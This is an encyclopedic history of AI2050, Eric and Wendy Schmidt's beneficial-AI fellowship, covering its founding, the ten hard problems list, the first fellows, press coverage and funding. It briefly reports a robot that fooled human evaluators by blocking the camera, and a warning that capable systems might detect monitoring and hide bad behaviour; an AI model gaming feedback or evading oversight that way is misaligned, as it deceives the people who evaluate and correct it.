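# The founding and 2022 launch of AI2050, Eric Schmidt's fellowship programme for beneficial AI

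## How Eric Schmidt and James Manyika founded AI2050

AI2050 is a philanthropic fellowship programme that pays researchers to work on problems its founders think critical if artificial intelligence (AI) is to benefit society. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and James Manyika, who spent 26 years at the consultancy McKinsey, conceived the programme and co-chair it. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced it on 16 February 2022 and named the first five fellows. The couple promised $125 million over five years. The awards follow a working list of ten "hard problems" and a motivating question: if AI has greatly benefited society by 2050, what happened? By March 2024, the programme had moved to Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that grew out of Schmidt Futures, and the organisation named a new group of fellows that month (Schmidt Sciences,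 2024).

### The founders and their venture

Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, stayed on as executive chairman until 2018 and advised the company on technology until 2020. He was also the founding chairman of the US Defense Department's Innovation Board, and from 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up.

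Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy had mostly concerned clean energy, food systems, the oceans and human rights. She and Eric Schmidt founded Schmidt Futures in 2017, according to its April 2022 brochure, *Fact Sheet for Partners*. Schmidt Futures sought out talented people early and paid for their ideas. In 2019 the Schmidts promised $1 billion to identify and support such people around the world, and by 2022 Schmidt Futures had programmes for teenagers, new graduates, postdoctoral scientists and mid-career inventors. AI2050 applied the same method to AI research, which helps to explain why it began as a fellowship rather than a laboratory or institute.

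AI2050 was also the couple's third new AI venture in five months. In October 2021 they formed the Special Competitive Studies Project, which makes recommendations on America's long-term competitiveness, and in December they endowed a programme at Yale University on AI and national power. Both concern the position of the United States. Schmidt Futures gave AI2050 the broader purpose of benefiting society, with researchers from many countries.

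As an undergraduate at the University of Zimbabwe in 1989, Manyika modelled and trained a neural network. He later researched AI and robotics at Oxford. He chaired McKinsey's economic research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, where he led work on how technology affects the economy. He became an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures in 2019. In early 2022, around the time of the launch, he joined Google as senior vice president for technology and society.

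Both co-chairs therefore had close ties to Google, a company that builds AI, though Schmidt's were in the past and Manyika's were current. The launch announcement does not mention Google. It introduces Schmidt by his work on the commission and Manyika by his advisory post. Two months later, in its April fact sheet, Schmidt Futures listed the Google job first in Manyika's profile. None of this is evidence that Google influenced AI2050.

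### The book and the journal issue

Schmidt Futures traced the idea for the programme to two publications. One was *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*, which Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In its announcement, Schmidt Futures wrote that AI2050 "stems in part from issues raised" in the book, but it did not list them.

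The book has chapters on global network platforms, on security and world order, and on human identity, and all three subjects reappeared in AI2050. The working list has an entry on competition and cooperation between countries and another on what it means to be human in the age of AI. Schmidt opened his launch statement with the question of what it means to be human: "AI will cause us to rethink what it means to be human." He returned to it in 2023, when Schmidt Futures named more fellows, saying that "AI is changing human knowledge, perception, identity, and reality."

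Schmidt argued for acting in 2022 by comparing AI to social media. In the early days of the internet and social media, he said, "no one thought these platforms would be used to disrupt elections" or to shape people's opinions and daily lives. He argued that AI would also have unintended consequences, and that the time to prepare was before they arrived. The comparison carried some weight because he had led Google through much of that period, but it is an incomplete case for AI2050. Paying researchers to look ahead is a sensible remedy if the trouble with social media was that nobody foresaw the harm. If companies had reasons to continue despite the harm, however, research helps only when somebody makes them act on it, and Schmidt did not say who would.

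The other source was an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published in April 2022. Manyika edited the issue, which was the journal's first on AI since 1988. In the 1988 issue, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had asked why *Daedalus* did not wait "until AI achieves something" before giving it an issue. Manyika's issue had 25 essays in ten sections, five on the development of AI and five on its effects on society.

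The overlap with AI2050 is much easier to trace here, because Manyika wrote the introduction to the issue and compiled the working list. *Getting AI Right* (Manyika, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. The first is shortcomings that can hurt people and reduce public trust: unsafe behaviour, biased or toxic output, intrusions on privacy, false statements and a lack of explainability. The second is the absence of abilities that would make AI more powerful, such as causal reasoning, generalising from one domain to another, and metacognition, the ability to reason about one's own thinking. *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (Manyika, as of June 2023) makes the same distinction in its first two entries. Entry one covers the scientific limits of current AI, including causal reasoning and "higher/meta-level cognition", and entry two covers safety, bias, toxicity, accuracy, privacy and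 explainability.

Other concerns carried over to the list almost word for word. In the introduction, Manyika wrote that "game-changing progress" on humanity's greatest challenges had long been a motive for building more capable AI; the goal in the fourth entry is "game-changing contributions" to those challenges. He also described a growing sense that researchers lack adequate theories for the "sociotechnical embedding" of AI, or how a system fits into the institutions and habits around it, and the seventh entry uses the same phrase. Manyika regretted the lack of diversity, especially of gender and race, among the people who research and develop AI. The sixth entry also concerns participation, though mainly by countries, organisations and groups outside the development of AI.

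Schmidt Futures published the first version of the list in February, two months before the journal issue appeared, but credited the forthcoming issue as an inspiration. Manyika was evidently working on both at once, so it is safer to attribute the parallels to the same thinking than to treat either the list or the introduction as the origin of the other.

### The first five fellows and the expert group

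The journal issue was a source of people as well as ideas. Schmidt Futures chose five professors for the launch, whom it later called Senior Fellows to distinguish them from more junior researchers:

| Fellow | Post in February 2022 | Project stated at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Director, Stanford Digital Economy Lab | None |
| Percy Liang | Director, Center for Research on Foundation Models, Stanford | Studying and improving foundation models |
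| Daniela Rus | Director, Computer Science and AI Laboratory, MIT | Liquid neural networks |
| Stuart Russell | Director, Center for Human-Compatible AI, University of California, Berkeley | Probabilistic programming |
| John Tasioulas | Director, Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | None |

Four of the five, all but Liang, also wrote for Manyika's issue of *Daedalus*. Russell contributed "If We Succeed", on the prospect of general-purpose AI, and Rus wrote about robots in "The Machines from Our Future". Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" warned against building AI to imitate and replace human workers, and Tasioulas wrote on humanistic ethics. Schmidt also contributed an essay, on great-power competition.

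The three stated projects are all technical. Foundation models are large models that developers train once on a lot of data and then adapt to many tasks; the language models behind today's chatbots are the best-known examples. Rus's liquid neural networks are inspired by the brain, and their internal dynamics keep adjusting to new data after training. In probabilistic programming, a researcher models a situation as a computer program that includes uncertain quantities, and the computer works out which values best explain the evidence. People can read the assumptions in such a program, so the approach suits Russell's stated goals of making AI easier to interpret, provably safe and better at its tasks.

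The announcement gives the posts held by Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Tasioulas, a philosopher of ethics and law, but describes no project for either. Their fields correspond to entries on the working list about the economy and about being human, but the launch material gives no further detail. *Schmidt Futures Launches AI2050 to Protect Our Human Future* (2022), posted on 17 February by Russell's own centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, repeats the description of his project and the size of the commitment. It adds little else and is mainly useful to historians for its date, one day after the launch.

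Schmidt Futures also planned an expert group to help find and support the programme's work. The first invitees included people who had collaborated on the working list and contributors to the *Daedalus* issue, but Schmidt Futures did not name them or say how many had accepted. The AI2050 pages of its April fact sheet profile Mira Murati, then a senior vice president at the AI company OpenAI, and Kobi Gal, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University and the University of Edinburgh, without saying what role either had in AI2050. Both had written for the *Daedalus* issue, so they may have been profiled as members of the expert group, but this is a guess.

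The group was still part of the plan when an undated Schmidt Futures job advertisement, *Manager of Delivery, AI2050*, described regular meetings of fellows, "our expert group", the broader AI community and other stakeholders. The programme's current website has nearly the same sentence but omits the expert group. The group may never have become a formal body, or the fellows may have taken over its function. In November 2022, Schmidt Futures (2022) already referred to a "community of AI2050 experts" that included the five Senior Fellows.

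### Who ran the programme

AI2050's two co-chairs had full-time commitments elsewhere and would not have run the programme from day to day, and it is difficult to establish who did so in 2022. Neither the launch announcement nor the April fact sheet names a programme director, although the fact sheet introduces Eddie Mandhry, on the page after AI2050, as the leader of another new programme, the Science of Talent Initiative. If AI2050 had had a director by then, the fact sheet would have been a natural place to say so. The November release, which announced the first Early Career Fellows, quotes Schmidt, Manyika and Eric Braverman, the chief executive of Schmidt Futures, but nobody with the title of director.

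Mark Greaves is the first person to appear with such a title. Schmidt Futures quoted him as executive director of AI2050 in its 2023 release on the second group of Senior Fellows. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves*, an official biography, he came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, where he had created and managed large AI research programmes. Earlier he had managed research at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and at Vulcan, the company that looked after the assets of the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Neither the biography nor The Org's *Mark Greaves*, an entry on a website of company organisation charts, gives the date he started at AI2050, though The Org's entry dates his next post, as head of the AI institute at Schmidt Sciences, to February 2024. Greaves was appointed before the 2023 release. He may have arrived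 after the November 2022 release, which doesn't mention him, but he could have been left out for other reasons.

Mike Belinsky is the most likely person to have worked on AI2050 before Greaves, but the evidence is indirect. The Org's *Mike Belinsky* lists him as a director of Talent Ventures at Schmidt Futures, where he helped design and launch new programmes, but it does not mention AI2050. Before that he advised foundations at the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) is better evidence of early involvement. It reviews research on the working list, covering publications up to January 2023, and Belinsky is among the people thanked for commenting on it. He later became a director in the AI institute at Schmidt Sciences and helped design its AI programmes, according to Schmidt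 Sciences' *Mike Belinsky*. Schmidt Sciences also lists him as an adviser on AI2050's team page. This evidence is consistent with Belinsky having helped set up the programme, but none of these documents calls him its first director.

In the job advertisement, the fullest account of the staff's work, Schmidt Futures offered $155,000 to $180,000 for a manager to develop and run the selection of fellows, check the backgrounds of candidates and partner organisations, take proposals to review committees, and track payments and progress afterwards. The team was small. The current page lists one executive director, one delivery manager, one associate and Belinsky, as well as the co-chairs and Wendy Schmidt.

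### The terms of the commitment

In the announcement, Eric and Wendy Schmidt promised $125 million over five years. That is an average of $25 million a year, but Schmidt Futures published no schedule. The awards would go to researchers at various stages of their careers for "bold and ambitious work", often across several disciplines, that is "typically hard to fund". Wendy Schmidt described the intended recipients as people who, like the couple, were "both optimistic and cautious about AI".

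Schmidt Futures promised that fellows would come from around the world and include researchers and practitioners in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America, but four of the first five were at American universities and the other was in Britain. It presented the five as examples of the range of research it wanted and said it aimed to name the next fellows later in 2022.

The announcement also doesn't state the size of any award, including those to the five fellows it names, or how Schmidt Futures had picked them. It says that details of a "nomination approach" would follow in the coming months, which suggested that the programme would not take open applications. It did settle on closed nominations, and Schmidt Sciences now tells researchers that there is no application. The selection criteria were also loose. A project had to address the working list, which the founders meant to update often,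 and be hard to fund elsewhere, which is a matter of judgment.

It was also unclear what would count towards the $125 million. According to the announcement, the awards would "primarily" support fellows, which left room for other spending. A limited liability company, Futures Action Network, operated Schmidt Futures, which combined the efforts of charitable and non-charitable entities that could make gifts, grants and investments. For example, Leech and colleagues report in their review that part of their support came from a grant by the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which the launch announcement never mentions. They do not state whether the grant counted towards the $125 million.

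A press release is good evidence of what donors intend and what terms they will state publicly, since they can later be held to both, but it is not evidence of what they spend. The Schmidts promised a total in February 2022. The first figure for a group of awards came only in November, when Schmidt Futures set aside up to $4 million for fifteen Early Career Fellows.

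## The 2050 question and the list of hard problems

Manyika arrived at the working list by asking a question about the future, which Schmidt Futures published in two wordings on the day of the launch. In the announcement he asked, "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" He then asked which problems people had solved, and which opportunities they had taken, to bring this about. The first working list opens with a longer wording, according to *[Link] Eric Schmidt’s new AI2050 Fund*, a forum post that reproduces part of the list. In this version, AI has been hugely beneficial "and generally acknowledged as such", and the question ends with what "we should be working on now".

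The difference would matter if, for example, AI had by 2050 cured several diseases and made most people richer, but half the public believed it had done more harm than good. This would count as success under the short wording and failure under the long one. The long wording makes public opinion part of the goal, so researchers have a reason to study trust in AI even where distrust does not reduce the benefits. It does not specify whose acknowledgement would count. The final words also turn a question about an imagined past into a request for a research agenda.

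Manyika kept the phrase about acknowledgement in his *Daedalus* introduction two months later and in a 2024 essay, but AI2050 still uses the short wording on its website. The founders may never have meant the two versions to differ.

### Reasoning back from success

The idea came from Stuart Russell, later one of the first five fellows. Manyika recalls in the introduction that Russell once posed a thought experiment to a conference panel that included Manyika. Manyika had forgotten the exact wording and his own answer, so AI2050's question is his reconstruction.

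Planners call this kind of exercise backcasting. They fix a good outcome, ask what must have happened to produce it, and then ask which of those things somebody could start on now. For example, if AI has helped doctors cure many diseases around the world by 2050, it must have been able to tell causes from coincidences in medical data, doctors must have had grounds to trust it, and poorer countries must have had access to it. The working list covers all three conditions. Nine of its ten entries begin with the word "Solved", as if Manyika were writing in 2050.

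A forecaster, by contrast, starts from the present and estimates how likely various outcomes are. Manyika's question takes success as given, so someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance could write the same list as someone who thinks it nearly certain.

An engineer who studies how a system might fail also reasons backwards, but from a disaster. A single fault can cause a disaster, whereas success usually needs many things to go right together. Starting from success therefore brings in matters such as education and access to AI, which an engineer looking for faults might never consider. However, people who imagine a history of success can easily overlook disasters that never happened. Manyika tried to guard against this by also asking about "the risks we averted", and the list includes catastrophic risks and misuse.

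The question also leaves out which problems should come first, how solving one might worsen another, and whether society should go on developing AI at all. Manyika addressed the last of these in his introduction, writing that stopping "hardly seems realistic" because of the economic stakes and the competition between countries and companies. He gave a "conditional yes" to the question of whether AI is worth it, provided people get the hard problems right. He did not say what people should do if AI keeps advancing while some of those problems remain unsolved, which is where an estimate of the odds would be most useful.

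The answers also depend on who is imagining 2050. The list's page credits Manyika with compiling it, while Leech and colleagues credit both Schmidt and Manyika with the original. The page mentions earlier work by the two co-chairs and "numerous conversations" with people who develop AI or study its effects, but it does not name these people or explain why these ten problems were chosen. Manyika acknowledged in his 2024 essay that his selection might be "an idiosyncratic view", as Irving Wladawsky-Berger reports in a blog summary, and he asked for debate that would lead to shared lists.

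### Ten problems in four groups

The current version of the list arranges the problems in four groups, which Manyika had already sketched in the introduction:

| Group | Problem | Some of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Scientific and technical limits of current AI | Causal reasoning, new scientific theories, use of resources |
| Capabilities | 2. Safety, security and other shortcomings that may cause harm or erode trust | Bias, accuracy, privacy, explainability |
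| Capabilities | 3. Control of increasingly powerful AI and its alignment with humans | Misspecified goals, self-improving systems, catastrophic risks |
| Impact | 4. Contributions to humanity's greatest challenges | Health, climate, mathematics, space exploration |
| Impact | 5. Economic challenges and opportunities | Future of work, intellectual property, competition |
| Impact | 6. Access to AI and participation in its development | Research resources, fair access to benefits |
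| Responsibility | 7. Responsible research and deployment in different settings | Open-source methods, testing, access to datasets |
| Responsibility | 8. Misuse, competition and cooperation among countries and companies | Autonomous weapons, treaties, races that sacrifice safety |
| Co-evolution | 9. Adaptation of governments and other institutions | Regulation, education, leaders' understanding of AI |
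| Co-evolution | 10. What it means to be human in the age of AI | Ethics, purpose, life without economic striving |

The entries are very different kinds of problem. Entry 1 is a research programme in computer science. In entry 10, Manyika asks, as the economist John Maynard Keynes did in 1930, how people should use their leisure once they no longer need to worry about making a living.

Manyika uses "solve" in a weak sense that includes solving a problem outright, making "dramatic advances" on it, or making enough progress to stay well ahead of new difficulties as AI and its uses change. The last of these suits a problem such as cyber-security, which is never permanently solved. But the list has no measure of how dramatic an advance must be or how far ahead is far enough, so critics could dispute AI2050's claim to success on almost any entry.

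Manyika partly filled this gap in the 2024 essay, which condensed the ten problems to five and gave each some markers of progress, though AI2050's own list still has none. Researchers could check some of these markers, such as whether AI assists more workers than it displaces, but others are too vague, like whether people are "robustly" debating what it means to be human alongside AI.

The first group covers both making AI more capable and making it safe. Entry 1 covers breakthroughs towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Manyika describes as AI at least as powerful as humans and applicable to any problem. Entries 2 and 3 cover ways to keep AI reliable and under control. There is a reasonable case for supporting both, since the enormous benefits assumed in the motivating question depend on capable AI, and unsafe AI might destroy them.

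AI companies already spend money on capability, so Leech and colleagues argue that extra work on entry 1 may achieve less than work on the other entries, which have less money and fewer researchers. They add that faster progress leaves society less time to prepare. The forum poster also expected the programme to advance capabilities and was unsure whether its net effect would be positive. The working list does not rank the problems or divide the money among them, so a researcher who makes AI more powerful is as eligible as one who makes it easier to control. Manyika's 2024 essay partly separated these two aims by treating alignment with powerful AI as its own problem.

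### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Despite the founders' plan for frequent updates, the version on AI2050's website dates from June 2023. The forum post reproduces entries 2, 3, 5 and 8 of the February 2022 version, and in all four the main statement of the problem is nearly the same in both versions. Manyika mostly changed the examples, as the three entries closest to safety show:

| Entry | Examples he removed | Examples he added |
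|---|---|---|
| 2. Safety and other shortcomings | Goal misspecification | Accuracy, misinformation and other information hazards, reliability, security, privacy and data integrity, social and psychological harms |
| 3. Control and alignment | Race conditions | Goal misspecification, drift and corruption; self-improving systems; use of tools and links to physical systems; systems of several agents; "gain of function" risks; alignment; plasticity |
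| 8. Competition and misuse | Mechanisms for safety and control | Governance of the most capable systems, ways to govern misuse by different types of actors |

Goal misspecification means giving a system a goal that differs from what its designers want. Leech and colleagues cite a robot that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched from a fixed viewpoint. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so it only seemed to grasp it. In 2022 Manyika listed such failures beside bias and toxic output. In 2023 he put them in the entry on controlling powerful AI, along with goals that drift or become corrupted.

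The new position makes more sense. Leech and colleagues write that entry 2 concerns harm from incompetent systems, while entry 3 concerns competent systems that act against people's intentions. Making a system more competent helps reduce ordinary errors, but it can also make the system more dangerous if it has the wrong goal.

Some of the other changes only removed duplication. Entry 3 no longer mentions race conditions, in which rivals neglect safety to get ahead, but entry 8 still does. Mechanisms for safety and control were cut from entry 8 and are the whole subject of entry 3. The additions on self-improving systems and on governing the most capable ones go further, because they draw attention to dangers that grow as AI advances.

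OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two versions of the list. This may help explain why Manyika added accuracy and misinformation to entry 2, and intellectual property and content creation to entry 5. It cannot be the whole explanation, because he had already discussed false information and privacy in his *Daedalus* introduction in April 2022. He had also mentioned the plasticity of human preferences, which he later added to entry 3.

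The review by Leech and colleagues offers some evidence on the remaining six entries. They cite the list on Schmidt Futures' website and cover research only up to January 2023, so they probably worked from the first version. Their ten problems match the June 2023 list in subject and order, which suggests that Manyika neither added nor dropped a problem. The 2023 version of entry 1 mentions AGI and their heading for it does not, but they shortened the headings, so the first version may have mentioned AGI too.

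### Whether the problems can be solved

Leech and colleagues set out to turn each of the ten problems into a research agenda. They focused on work published between 2017 and 2022 and added a short update on AI capabilities before publishing the review in 2024. *Ten Hard Problems*, an online summary by Garfinkel, Leech and colleagues, gives the review's length as about 43,000 words, with some 600 references.

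A Schmidt grant helped pay for this study of the founders' own list, which is a reason for caution. The researchers still questioned the value of more work on capabilities, but they accepted Schmidt and Manyika's ten problems as their framework and did not ask whether a different ten would have been better.

The review is most useful where Garfinkel and colleagues replace a broad problem with narrower questions. For entry 1, they list five disagreements among experts about deep learning, the method behind most current AI, including whether it can produce causal models and long-term plans. They add a sixth disagreement, over whether it can learn from a few examples, as people do. For entry 4, they cite poor research methods as one obstacle, reporting that none of 62 AI models for Covid imaging was fit for clinical use. For entry 7, they count about 84 documents setting out AI principles, which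 usually lack a technical agenda or any enforcement.

They also use this narrowing to answer a more general objection, that the ten may be "wicked problems". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used the term for social problems that by their nature have no solution, because facts and values are entangled, nobody has a conclusive test of success, and planners cannot learn by trial and error. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote this part of the review, contrasts a city's water supply with its public transport. Engineers understand how to deliver water and can design a nearly optimal system, whereas a transport system involves many more choices, each with both good and bad consequences.

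Garfinkel argues that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the ten problems are not wicked. He treats wickedness as a matter of degree and separates the factual parts of a problem from the parts that depend on values. If people agree on how to score the outcomes, he says, a largely factual problem should have a nearly optimal solution. Entries 1 and 4 qualify because researchers can check whether an AI system has a new ability or has contributed to a scientific discovery.

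He concedes that entries 3 and 6 to 9 are better candidates for wicked problems, because they directly involve human values and there is no agreed test for their solutions. Under entry 9, for example, technology that helps informed voters control their government is progress only for people who prefer democracy. He also accepts that work on entry 10 can never be finished, though he thinks the history of philosophy provides a working understanding of the problem.

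This is a large concession, covering half the list, or six entries if entry 10 counts. The two entries that Garfinkel defends most confidently are the ones he calls "the accelerator pedal", where researchers and money are already most plentiful. His condition that people agree on how to score outcomes is also difficult to meet, since lack of agreement is much of what makes a problem wicked. For fairness in entry 2, for example, a researcher can test whether a system makes mistakes at the same rate for two groups of people, but somebody must first decide that this is the right kind of fairness.

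A narrower question can still be useful. Leech and colleagues suggest that people with different values could agree on "intent alignment", which means building a system that at least tries to do what its user intends. This avoids the question of whose values are correct, but it does not protect anyone from a user with bad intentions, so part of the disagreement remains in entry 8, on misuse. Entry 10 also has factual parts. Chess programs have outplayed people for about 25 years, yet human chess has an audience many thousands of times larger than machine chess does. This is some evidence that people can find meaning in an activity that machines do better, though it does not settle what makes a life meaningful.

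Garfinkel's division between facts and values also misses a difficulty with entry 3. Leech and colleagues warn that a capable system might detect monitoring and hide its undesirable behaviour, and by 2024 they could cite rudimentary examples. Even if everyone agreed about values, a good test result would then be weak evidence of safety, and a serious failure might leave no chance to learn by trial and error. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that researchers can make progress on well-chosen parts of all ten problems, not that solving those parts would solve the whole list.

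## How the press and researchers received the launch

Journalists who covered the launch wrote more about Schmidt and his money than about the ten problems. They relied mainly on the announcement and on an interview that Schmidt and Manyika gave to the *Financial Times*. Arab News' *Ex-Google Eric Schmidt launches $125m fund to back AI research* (2022) summarised the interview on 16 February, the day of the launch, without adding any facts.

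Arab News and several other outlets called AI2050 a "fund", a word Schmidt Futures did not use for it in the announcement. The word suggests money already set aside, but the Schmidts had promised to provide the money over five years. In *Eric Schmidt "Investing 150 Billion Won in AI Problem-Solving Research"*, a Korean report based on a story by the American broadcaster CNBC, Jung also wrongly described Schmidt Futures as a nonprofit foundation.

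### What the founders told journalists

The FT interview covered who would choose the fellows, which the announcement had left out. City A.M.'s *Former Google boss launches $125m philanthropic fund to tackle AI issues*, which quotes the interview, reports that Schmidt would make the funding decisions with Manyika, who was acting in a personal capacity. Techzine, which also quotes the FT, adds Schmidt's assurances that candidates could not work for companies and that Google was not involved. Neither outlet reports whether the two men had chosen the first five fellows in the same way, or whether the planned expert group would have a say.

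These accounts are second-hand and differ in small ways, so they are more reliable on the substance of the interview than on its exact wording. Techzine quotes Schmidt as hoping to find "the next generation of researchers to make discoveries in these areas". City A.M.'s version adds that the researchers are "perfectly timed" to make them. City A.M. also describes Schmidt as the programme's chair, though he and Manyika were co-chairs. The Decoder's *Ex Google CEO Eric Schmidt invests in AI that helps us all* reports that companies could not receive funding, which is a looser rule than a ban on funding their employees.

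Schmidt told the FT that many people had expressed concern about AI but "very few people are working on solutions". Manyika said this was because most of the money in AI goes into commercial applications, and it is much harder to raise money for the difficult problems. All five of the first fellows already directed research centres, so they were hardly the next generation. The junior researchers whom Schmidt Futures named in November fit that description better.

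Schmidt also expanded on his comparison with social media, telling the FT that AI could have a greater effect, for good or ill, because it can "understand and target and change people's behaviour, belief systems". He at least identified a way AI might cause harm, and one that researchers can study.

Fox Business' *Former Google CEO commits $125M to launch AI initiative* quoted an email from Manyika explaining the programme's aims. He wrote that AI2050 would try to "simultaneously maximize the upside potential, while mitigating the downside risks", and that both aims depended above all on building "more capable and more general AI" that was also safe and trusted by the public. Making AI more capable was a goal not stated in the announcement, but Manyika gave no example of a new ability that AI should have. His examples of "things we need to get right", such as bias, explainability and goal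 misspecification, all concerned safety and trust.

Unlike most coverage, The Decoder discussed the working list itself. It counted ten items at the launch, which confirms that the June 2023 revision did not change the number. MoneyWeek's *Eric Schmidt*, a profile that draws on the FT, was more sceptical. It quoted the programme's remit as advancing AI "that everyone can generally agree is beneficial to society" and called this "a tough ask".

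### Rediet Abebe

Some early reports included Rediet Abebe, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who is not on the official lists. Jung, citing CNBC's report of 16 February, names Abebe and Russell as the first recipients and says that Abebe was studying how AI could help reduce socioeconomic inequality. City A.M. and Arab News, which both drew on the FT, also list a funded project on inequality but do not name the researcher. None of the three projects in the announcement matches this project.

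Later that week, VentureBeat reported that Abebe "said she hadn't received an award" and had asked for her name to be removed from consideration. In the same sentence, it called her "one of the first recipients", which is hard to reconcile with her statement. VentureBeat gave no reasons for her request, and Jung did not mention it.

A copy of the announcement archived in April 2024 names five fellows and omits Abebe, but it was saved too late to show whether Schmidt Futures changed the text after publishing it. CNBC and the FT may both have received advance information that included her, which would explain why the inequality project appears in reports based on each of them, but there is no direct evidence of this. It is unclear whether she had initially agreed to take part.

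Later records support her statement that she had no award. In its November 2022 release, Schmidt Futures counted five Senior Fellows from the launch, and Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists the same five for 2022.

### Whether the money was enough

VentureBeat's main criticism was that AI2050 was too small to change who does AI research. Kyle Wiggers, who wrote the article, called such funds "a start" but argued that putting academics on a level with corporate researchers would take far more money. He cited three figures to show how far companies had drawn research away from universities:

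- The share of AI research with corporate ties, through either funding or affiliation, doubled to 79% between 2008–09 and 2018–19.
- The share of AI publications with an author at a company rose from about 0% in 2006 to 40% in 2014.
- Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft hired 52 tenure-track AI professors between 2004 and 2018.

Wiggers does not name the studies behind these figures. The first implies that about 40% of research already had corporate ties in 2008–09, yet in the second, corporate authorship was near zero only a couple of years earlier. The measures differ, since a professor can take a company's money without working there, and the studies may also have counted different sets of papers. The third figure amounts to fewer than four professors a year across three very large companies. That number alone does not show a serious loss, though it could be one if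 the professors were leaders in their fields.

Comparing the sums of money gives stronger support to his argument. Wiggers mentions Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the spending of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, gives figures for the federal government as a whole:

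| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $125 million over five years | AI2050 |
| NSF | More than $220 million | 11 new AI research institutes and related work |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Investment in OpenAI |
| US government, requested for 2022 | $1.7 billion | Civilian AI research and development |
| US government, estimated for 2021 | $6 billion | All AI research and development |

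AI2050 was small compared with both corporate spending and public funding. Its total commitment was an eighth of Microsoft's investment in a single company, and its annual average was about 1.5% of what the Biden administration had requested for civilian AI research in 2022.

How much the size of AI2050's funding matters depends on the research. Wiggers cites experts who told *Wired* in 2020 that corporate research encourages an "unscientific fixation" on projects that need powerful data centres, and adds that few others can afford to replicate work on huge language models. AI2050 could not pay for much research of that kind, but philosophers and economists mostly need time and assistants, and a modest grant can pay for both. Manyika's remark that companies neglect the difficult problems partly answers Wiggers, because a small sum can make a large difference to a field with very little money.

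Wiggers also acknowledged that academic research has its own concentration of power. Elite universities have much of the computing power, and a dozen universities created the datasets that researchers use most of the time. The first AI2050 fellows all came from elite universities, so choosing them did not reduce this concentration.

### Safe choices and more capable AI

One reader of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion concerns the dangers of advanced AI, made a different complaint. Commenting on *Eric Schmidt's new AI2050 fund*, the reader called the remit broad but the choices so far "very safe and conservative". That was a fair description of the people, since the director of a well-known centre can usually find money more easily than most researchers. Their projects may still have been ones that nobody else would fund, but the announcement gave too few details for outsiders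 to tell.

Another commenter expected the programme to advance AI capabilities. Manyika's email to Fox Business supports this, because he presented more capable AI as part of the aim. A third comment partly defended the choice of Liang because his centre's first paper and a workshop had covered the risks of foundation models closely. That is relevant to how carefully he would work, but according to the announcement he was improving the models as well as studying them.

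Similar confusion about the purpose of the money arose on the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Pablo's wiki entry, *Schmidt Futures*, at first described the $125 million as support for "AI safety researchers". Another contributor objected that only "very roughly 40%" was for AI ethics and safety combined, and the entry now refers to AI researchers in general. The contributor gave no source for the 40%, so the figure is only a guess, but the breadth of the working list shows that the correction was right.

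### Independence from industry

According to the founders, the money for AI2050 came from the Schmidts, and Google had no part in the programme. But the programme still depended on people with an interest in Google and other AI companies. Schmidt had made his fortune largely at Google, and Manyika worked there while he compiled the list of problems and helped choose who would work on them.

The announcement left out Manyika's job at Google, but Fox Business, VentureBeat, City A.M. and Techzine all reported it, which was among the most useful things the press did. The programme later became more open about the job. Penn Engineering's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI*, a copy of a later release, introduces him as co-chair of AI2050 and a senior vice president at Google.

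The ban on company employees applied only to the people receiving money, so Manyika could choose fellows although he was ineligible to be one. He acted in a personal capacity and did not represent Google, but he still had a stake in its success. If a researcher had proposed to study harm from Google's language models, Manyika would have been judging work that could damage his employer. He could have left such decisions to somebody else, but neither Schmidt Futures nor these outlets mentioned a rule that required it.

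As an example of why this kind of conflict worries researchers, VentureBeat reports that Google fired Timnit Gebru, a leading AI researcher, amid a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Gebru claimed that the company was retaliating for her email criticising its management. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, wrote that the paper fell short of the company's publication standards because it left out recent research. The dispute was unrelated to AI2050 and took place before Manyika joined Google.

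The founders chose Brynjolfsson, a critic of AI built to replace workers, and put competition on the working list, which is some evidence that they did not avoid critics of the industry. This evidence is limited because Schmidt Futures did not publish the names of people it rejected.

The ban also did not keep fellows out of business after their awards. Schmidt Sciences noted in a 2024 release that Rus had established the company Liquid AI and that Fei-Fei Li, a later Senior Fellow, had co-founded World Labs. A company can bring research into wider use, but a fellow who owns part of one also has a commercial interest in the results.

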